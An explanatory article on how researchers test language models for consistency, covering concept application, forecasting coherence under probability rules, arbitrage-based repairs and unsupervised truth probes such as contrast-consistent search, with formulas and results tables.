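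They then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to some other fact. The models seemed to have stored the two directions as separate entries, although these tests could have missed a more complex link between them. If the entries are separate, a model can pass a reversal check by learning the fact twice, and correcting one entry might leave the other unchanged.

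## Stating a concept and applying it

A tester can also compare how a model handles a concept in different tasks, such as defining it, producing an example and judging whether something is an example. The model is consistent if it applies the same standard in each task. For example, if it offers two words as a slant rhyme (words with similar but not identical sounds), it should also call them a slant rhyme when asked in a new conversation.

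In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with its own answers 76% of the time on average across five kinds of task. Guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 reached 95% on factual questions but only 62% on puzzles that involved changing one number in an equation.

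### How this differs from two yes/no answers

In the albatross test, the tester writes both questions and knows how their true answers are related. In a test of roles, the second question is about the model's own first reply. Two models may therefore face very different second questions, and judging will be easier for a model that produces simple examples.

The first reply is also an attempt at a task rather than a claim. Someone who draws a horse badly and admits that it doesn't look like a horse hasn't contradicted themselves, because they may know what a horse looks like without being able to draw one. If the concept is clear enough to settle whether an example fits, a model that rejects its own example has made an error somewhere, but it may have produced a bad example and then judged it correctly.

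A model that approves everything will seem perfectly consistent if the tester only asks it for correct answers. Li and colleagues therefore asked for both right and wrong answers on some tasks, so a consistent model would sometimes have to respond "false". On other tasks, the model had to choose between two options in random order.

Comparing probabilities is harder than comparing verdicts. A model asked to name a noble gas may say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though it should accept both. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out how the two roles should be related in an ideal rational agent:

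$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot r.$$

$p_V$ is the probability the agent assigns to an answer being correct. $p_G$ is its probability of giving that answer when asked for a correct one, and $p_{G'}$ is its probability of giving the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. The factor $r$ is close to 1 if how common a word is affects both requests equally.

Suppose the agent says "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. For "oganesson", the figures are 0.1% and 0.001%. In both cases the first figure is 100 times the second, so the agent should be about 99% sure that each answer is correct. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not rational agents and that asking them for wrong answers may not work as well as asking for right ones.

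### Do exams for people work for models?

A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions will reveal it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same exam is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

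They define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \implies f=f^*.$$

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. But if a model can interpret the concept in ways outside $F_h$, the set of human interpretations, it may answer them all correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake façades of Potemkin villages.

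Their condition is stricter than it needs to be. An exam still works when models make mistakes that no person would make, as long as its questions catch those mistakes too.

Some evidence suggests that models go wrong in different ways from people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that people and models gave for ConceptARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Some rules were correct but not what the puzzle's designer intended. Models, but not people, referred to objects much less often in these rules than in the intended ones.

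### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But on concepts they had defined correctly, the models misclassified about 28% of examples. They also failed 40% of tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. (The published rate for classification is 0.55 because the paper doubles it, so that 1 means no better than guessing.)

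In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this combination incompatible with any human understanding of the concept. It could also be a failure of execution, as when someone who knows what a horse looks like draws one badly, though most people who can explain the rhyme scheme would find it easy to supply a rhyming word.

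*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated the first objection. When they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. But without results from people, nobody knows how much of the gap is specific to models.

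The post also objects that doubling inflates the error rates. This is fair for classification, but the post wrongly halves the other two rates too, even though the paper had not doubled them.

Some of the failures may come from the answer key or the task conditions rather than a poor grasp of the concepts. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of those about psychological biases. For the biases, the answer key was the majority opinion of three psychologists on whether a Reddit poster showed, for example, "naive cynicism". The game theory tasks that asked for new examples added numerical conditions, such as a 3×3 game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes. One condition required a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice across the two players. Taken literally, this is impossible, because two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game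 must receive the same payoff.

### Rejecting one's own examples

A model that misapplies a concept may have a wrong but stable idea of it, or its idea may change between writing examples and judging them. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each was an example. A model that always answered "yes" would be consistent only half the time.

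The reported incoherence scores range from 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest overall score in the table is 0.03. Each score is twice the rate at which a model's judgment contradicted its own earlier output. That rate was 32% for GPT-4o, which had the worst score, and less than 2% for o3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, about the same as guessing.

The LessWrong post calls this the more interesting measure and reports that reasoning models did better on it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3. But reasoning models did no better on a broader test, in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, including some they had deliberately made incorrect. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. A model has more chances to make a mistake over several steps. Its instructions were also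 to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so a stricter grader might look less consistent.

### Are consistent models safer?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes. They were testing the plausible assumption that, when two models do equally well on benchmarks, the more self-consistent one is preferable, especially when a model has to check its own work.

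They gave ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 12 tests based on questions from five benchmarks. The models identified 491 concepts behind these questions, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. In two of the tests, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that a particular option became correct, then had to choose that option. In the other ten, it wrote something and then had to confirm a description of it:

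| What the model writes | What it should then confirm | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| An example of the concept | It is a valid example | 0.89 |
| A non-example | It is an invalid example | 0.67 |
| An example and its attributes | It has all the attributes | 0.78 |
| An example with a wrong attribute | It lacks at least one attribute | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | All are valid | 0.60 |
| A list of properties | The concept reliably has them | 0.77 |
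| A right answer with right reasoning | Both are right | 0.66 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | Only the answer is right | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | The reasoning is incomplete | −0.08 |

The scores are corrected for chance. If a model agrees with itself at a rate $p$ and guessing would produce agreement at a rate $p_0$, its score is

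$$\frac{p-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

For a yes/no test, $p_0$ is 1/2, so 75% agreement gives a score of 0.5. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative score is worse.

The medical mistakes come from Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues' *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025). They simulated conversations between a model playing a doctor and a model playing a patient, had a model pick out the doctor's mistakes, and turned each mistake into a short scenario. They kept scenarios in which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake, and medical experts confirmed 215 of these. In one scenario, a patient's seizures had increased from monthly to once or twice a week. A model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the experts considered same-day contact or emergency care necessary.

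The experts judged the mistakes and scenarios, but another language model decided whether each tested model had repeated a mistake. GPT-5.2 repeated 47% of the mistakes, and Mistral Large repeated 87%.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then related each model's mistakes on a medical concept, $Y$, to its consistency on that concept, $C$, and its accuracy on medical exam questions, $A$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C).$$

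The coefficient on consistency, $\beta_2$, was 1.116. For a model that repeats 70% of the mistakes, roughly the average, a rise of one standard deviation in consistency would correspond to repeating about 75%.

### How strong is the link?

The $p$-value for this coefficient was below one in a million when Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed errors to be correlated within each concept. It rose to 0.036 when they also allowed errors to be correlated within each model. The larger value is more appropriate because the relationship comes mainly from differences between models, and there are very few models. The medical analysis dropped Gemini 3 Pro, and its 440 combinations of model and concept, over 49 concepts, imply that it included nine models rather than ten.

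Even a $p$-value of 0.036 is probably too low. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to this kind of analysis, standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. A common adjustment for nine clusters would raise the $p$-value to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The effect also disappears within a single model. After Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for differences between models, the coefficient fell to 0.147 ($p$ = 0.66), so a model was not noticeably more prone to mistakes on the concepts it applied more consistently. However, the spread of the scores suggests that each model took each test only once per concept, and the resulting noise could hide a real relationship.

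The data are observational and cover few models, so any other difference between the models could explain the link. Controlling for exam accuracy may not help much, since the average was already 90%. Proniakin and colleagues also chose which scenarios to keep based on the failures of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which biases the results against those two models.

The test on incomplete reasoning accounts for much of the effect. Without it, the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.617 ($p$ = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig see a parallel between incomplete reasoning and the medical mistakes, many of which are omissions. But to pass this test, a model must first write an explanation with something missing. A very thorough model might fail because it left nothing out, and the same thoroughness could help it avoid medical omissions. The correlation would then have little to do with whether the model applies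 concepts consistently.

### Consistency or saying yes?

In all ten tests in the table, the consistent answer is "yes", even when the model writes a non-example, because the question is then whether the text is an invalid example. A model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. The correction for chance wouldn't prevent this, because it assumes that a guessing model says "yes" half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

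The models don't say "yes" to everything, since they confirmed that their reasoning was incomplete only 46% of the time. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models lean toward "no", whether or not "no" signals agreement. Response bias can still distort comparisons between models, because any that say "no" more readily than others will look less consistent for that reason alone.

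GPT-4o was the least coherent of the nine models in the 2025 study, where half the consistent answers were "no". It was among the most consistent on several tests in the 2026 study, where the consistent answer was always "yes". A tendency to say "yes" would produce this pattern, but the studies also used different concepts and tasks, so the results don't prove that GPT-4o has that tendency.

### What the medical data support

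A high score on these tests is not a good reason to trust a model's medical advice. GPT-4o scored at least 0.84 on three of the four reasoning tests, yet it repeated 85% of the medical mistakes. Its agreement may come partly from saying "yes" and partly from using the same mistaken standard in both roles, neither of which would make its advice safer.

The data don't justify choosing a less consistent model, though. Mistral Large repeated the most mistakes, but it was far from consistent on some tests, and denied that its own non-examples were invalid 72% of the time. To establish that more consistent models make more mistakes, researchers would need many more models and a version of the tests in which "no" is the consistent answer half the time.

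## Probabilities that must fit together

A tester can check immediately whether a forecast about 2028 and related forecasts together obey the rules of probability, even though nobody can grade the forecast until the outcome is known.

Researchers can also test forecasters on past events that the model didn't see in training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that web searches can leak the outcome in these tests, because articles change after publication and search rankings reflect later events. Consistency checks avoid this problem because they can be run before the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

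### A bet that loses whatever happens

Forecasts are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. The classic argument for coherence treats probabilities as prices. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of a forecaster who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. The forecaster buys a ticket on each for a total of $1.10. Only one ticket pays out $1, so the forecaster loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the probabilities had added up to 0.9, an opponent could have bought both tickets from the forecaster for 90 cents and made 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

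The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Coherent forecasts rule out a Dutch book because they all come from a single probability distribution. Under that distribution, every bet at the forecast prices has an average payoff of zero, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money in every outcome would have an average payoff above zero, so no such combination exists.

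Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, score a model by the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against its forecasts, using tickets with a total face value of $1. This profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that moves furthest. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in a certain range, 38.33% for the adjacent range, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. The first two forecasts add up to about 3.3 points less than the third. An opponent can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges, sell a third of a ticket on the combined range, and gain 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. Raising the first two forecasts and lowering the third by about 1.1 points each would remove the contradiction. The bets are hypothetical and serve only to measure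 incoherence.

### Rules for related forecasts

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks. Here $p$ is the forecaster's probability.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A reworded) |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B), if A implies B |
| Conjunction | p(A and B) is at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 |
| Disjunction | p(A or B) is at least the larger of p(A) and p(B), and at most their sum |
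| And–or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B) |
| Separate parts | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × p(not B) |

Under the consequence check, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. For the conjunction check, suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and 60% on Sunday. The chance of rain on both days must then be between 30% and 60%. It can't exceed the lower of the two forecasts, and it can't be below 30% because the forecasts add up to 130%. For the conditional check, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing the lower house and a 40% chance of passing the upper house if it passes the lower, it must have a 20% chance of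 passing both.

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the combined questions, including detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and used another model call to reject faulty ones, though some errors probably remain. A model may also legitimately give different probabilities when it plays different roles, so *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing coherence within a fixed role, such as weather forecaster.

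### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Fluri and colleagues measured inconsistency under negation by adding the probabilities given to a statement and its negation and taking the distance of the total from 1. By this measure, the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) are equally bad, since both totals miss by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues consider this counterintuitive and propose a measure that treats errors near 0% and 100% as more serious.

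The forecaster's probabilities are the starting prices in an imaginary market. A trader can change a price and is paid according to how much the change improved it. A trader who moves the price of an event from $a$ to $p$ earns $\log p - \log a$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-a)$ if it doesn't. If trades didn't move the prices, the trader could repeat a winning bet forever and earn an infinite amount from any contradiction.

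Suppose the forecaster gives an event probability $a$ and its negation probability $b$. The trader moves these prices to $p$ and $1-p$, which are coherent. The total profit from the two changes is

$$2\log p - \log a - \log(1-b)$$

if the event happens, and

$$2\log(1-p) - \log(1-a) - \log b$$

if it doesn't. Raising $p$ increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the trader guarantees the most by making them equal. Call this guaranteed profit $V$. Solving each expression for its price gives

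$$p = e^{V/2}\sqrt{a(1-b)}, \qquad 1-p = e^{V/2}\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}.$$

The left-hand sides add up to 1, so

$$V = -2\log\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

For (0.5, 0.6), the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and $V$ is about 0.010. For (0.89, 0.01), they are 0.939 and 0.033, and $V$ is about 0.057, more than five times as large.

The second pair is worse because the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, which is eleven times the 1% given by the other forecast. An insurer who relied on the 1% figure would charge far too little if the 11% figure were right. In the first pair, the forecasts put the chance that the event won't happen at 50% and 60%, a difference that would change few decisions.

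This is a choice about which errors matter, and the Dutch book argument doesn't require it. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs the same score, 0.05. Besides being sensitive to extreme forecasts, the logarithmic measure has the advantage of tolerating small differences, so the pair (0.5, 0.51) scores only about 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when $V$ reaches 0.01, which is about the score of (0.5, 0.6).

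### GPT-4 and o1-mini

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions and their variants. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than a set amount.

| Check | What counted as a strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Total misses 1 by more than 0.2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings differ by more than 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
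| Change over time | Forecasts are badly out of order (rank correlation below 0.6) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Two products that should be equal differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check used quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. The fourth compared p(A given B) × p(B) with p(B given A) × p(A), both of which should equal p(A and B).

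GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may continue to expose errors as models improve. But the high failure rate on Bayes' rule is hard to compare with the others, because its score was the square root of the gap between two products that should be equal. The same cutoff of 0.2 therefore allowed a gap of only 0.04.

Randomness explained only a small part of the inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than 20% as many strong violations as when they paraphrased it.

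Paleka and colleagues tested newer models in 2024, including o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On questions from prediction sites, o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks, 56% of paraphrase checks, 41% of conditional checks, 27% of consequence checks and 24% of conjunction checks. These rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because the threshold was stricter. The pair (0.5, 0.6) was enough to fail, while Fluri and colleagues counted only gaps at least twice that size. The consequence and conjunction checks are also easier to pass because they allow a range of answers.

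### Current forecasting systems

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be built from these ranges, such as "one of the two middle ranges". Each question had its own session.

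None of the models was fully coherent, but some came much closer than others. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.002, so moving each forecast by at most 0.2 percentage points would typically have made the set coherent. For Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.199, which corresponds to changes of up to about 20 percentage points.

The most coherent model was still sensitive to irrelevant details. Its incoherence increased when the person asking mentioned that they had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. It increased most when the person expressed optimism about the stock or reported a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%". Averaging repeated answers helped little, since 95% of its answers were identical across five runs.

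When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry and colleagues found something similar with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the forecasts broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. The sample was small, and these rates don't measure the size of the contradictions. But both studies suggest that models can apply the rules when they see the questions together. A model that can see its earlier answer of 30% can work out that the negation should get 70% without having a stable view of the event.

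A model with web search can still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions from prediction markets and public data. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, another model filtered them, and the researchers found no faulty relationships in a sample of 150 groups. The average squared error on negation pairs was 0.047, equivalent to every pair's total missing 100% by about 22 percentage points. For lists of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the equivalent miss was 47 points.

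Because GPT-5.1 answered each question independently, it may have found different evidence for related questions. For example, it might read about a candidate's party when asked about one margin of victory and about the economy when asked about another. The forecasts would still be incoherent, but partly because the system had read different evidence for each.

*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) reports that common methods for estimating a model's confidence systematically violate coherence even when they appear well calibrated.

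Market prices can also be incoherent. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a weather market whose prices implied that a total above 3 inches was more likely than a total above 2 inches. Possible causes include a lack of trading and slow updates to related prices. A language model identified the contradiction and used it when deciding how to bet.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

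If more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, consistency could help people choose between forecasters before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average arbitrage score and its Brier score. Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

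| Check | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Separate parts | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

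The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, but the negation check, the simplest and most familiar, gave opposite results on the two.

The 0.92 is the highest of 20 correlations, so it is likely to be partly luck. The study included only eight models, some tested with more than one style of prompt, and excluded forecasters that did worse than chance. More recent training data may also have made some models more accurate.

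General ability could also explain much of the link, since stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that error rates on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The correlations for the combined consistency score were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. MMLU would therefore have been almost as useful for ranking these forecasters.

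Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. General ability may explain this too. The models' Brier scores also ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different accuracy. Several models were trained on data from after the test period, so they may have known some of the outcomes.

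Training provides more direct evidence that accuracy can lead to consistency. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency between questions. Even so, the model's forecasts became much more consistent on the long-term checks that Paleka and colleagues designed.

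### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making forecasts consistent improves their accuracy. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates related ones, and gets a forecast for each from an ordinary model (GPT-4o mini in these experiments). It then calculates the coherent prices that the imaginary trader would choose and returns the one for the original question. If the model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, ArbitrageForecaster returns 45% for the event.

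The new forecasts can still be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase, and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first forecast with the second to get about 55% for the first question, and the second with the third to get about 65% for the second question. Repeating the process brings the forecasts closer together.

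In the experiments, ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, especially negation, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

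The trader's guaranteed profit means that the corrected pair of forecasts has a better total logarithmic score whatever happens, but the gain may come entirely from one of the two. If the event in the example happens, lowering its probability from 50% to 45% makes that forecast's score worse, though lowering the negation from 60% to 55% more than makes up for it. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the first forecast, so its answer can become less accurate even though the pair's total score improves.

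Moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set reduces their total squared error in every possible outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates and extends this known result. Yuan and colleagues show that the correction can still make an individual forecast worse. In their example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction moves the first forecast from exactly right to 5 points too high, and reduces the second forecast's error from 20 points to 15.

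A better repair needs some evidence about which forecast is wrong. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them. They compared it with simpler methods, measuring accuracy only on the original questions:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 1" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
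| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other less accurate. Some of the trained model's advantage may come from using several forecasts per question, since averaging ten runs achieved about two-thirds of the gain. But the reasoning clearly helped, because without it the trained model's improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

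### Answering 50% to everything

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It also passes the consequence, conjunction, disjunction and and–or checks, making seven out of ten. Its Brier score is 0.25 however the events turn out.

A forecaster that always says 50% fails the other three checks because their rules can't hold when every probability is 50%. In the conditional check, 50% × 50% is 25%, but the forecaster says 50% for both events happening. In the chained version, 50% × 50% × 50% is 12.5%, but the forecaster says 50% for all three events happening. In the separate parts check, the parts add up to 100%, but the forecaster says 50% for the whole.

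On the news questions, these three checks had the strongest correlations with accuracy. On the prediction-site questions, two of them had the strongest correlations, but the separate parts check had a correlation of only 0.20. One possible explanation is that models can score well on negation by staying close to 50% when they have little information, while the conditional checks penalize such answers. Nobody has tested this.

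Training can produce this kind of empty consistency. Dragonevskiy trained a small model to answer factual questions and penalized it for any guaranteed profit an opponent could make by betting against its probabilities. Two of the four runs became coherent at the expense of accuracy, which fell to chance on questions that required chaining facts together. In these runs, the model either gave everything a probability of about 50% or gave extreme probabilities that fitted together but had little to do with the facts.

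More checks can catch the first kind of failure but not necessarily the second. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, whatever events the tester asks about.

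## Whether linked answers come from one internal representation

Suppose a model says that an albatross is an organism and rejects the claim that it is not. It may have used one stored fact for both answers, or learned each answer separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect of models that can state a fact in both directions. Someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish the two cases, even from the pattern of errors across linked questions.

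The difference matters when the fact changes, because correcting only one of two separately learned answers makes a consistent model inconsistent.

Researchers can look further by reading the model's internal activity, or by changing one stored fact and seeing which other answers change with it.

### Using negation to search for truth

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the text is true. Researchers usually train probes on statements already labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with a consistency check, a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

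CCS takes a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and completes it once with "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). Exactly one completion is true. The model reads both, and CCS records the activations. The most obvious difference between them is the final word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" completion, and does the same for "No". A probe then turns the adjusted activations $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the completion is true:

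$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize the average, over all questions, of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is the negation check for probabilities. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, but a probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything. The second term prevents this by penalizing the smaller probability unless it is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 1.13.

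The loss stays the same if all the probabilities are reversed, so it can't be used to tell which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, but also described a way to choose without an answer key.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's internal activations, without labels, to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Burns and colleagues hoped that very few features other than truth would behave this way, so that a probe with a low loss would probably have found truth. Across five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any leaning toward one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

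CCS also stayed accurate when the model's answers got worse. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions, which lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently still carried information that the answers no longer reflected and that question-and-answer tests could not have revealed.

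### Other features that satisfy negation

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a perfect CCS loss has no necessary connection with truth. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe gives $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss is then

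$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

This probe satisfies negation perfectly but detects only whether the number of letters is even. A second proof, using a slightly corrected loss, shows that any CCS probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss.

The proofs don't show that training would actually find such a probe, or that a probe as simple as the one in CCS could compute it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS did well at sorting movie reviews into positive and negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, its accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their starting values, produced a probe that separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

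A more realistic version included the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert everyone agreed with. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have represented the opinion itself, since a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the completion.

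In another experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice classified texts correctly, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies but did well on other topics.

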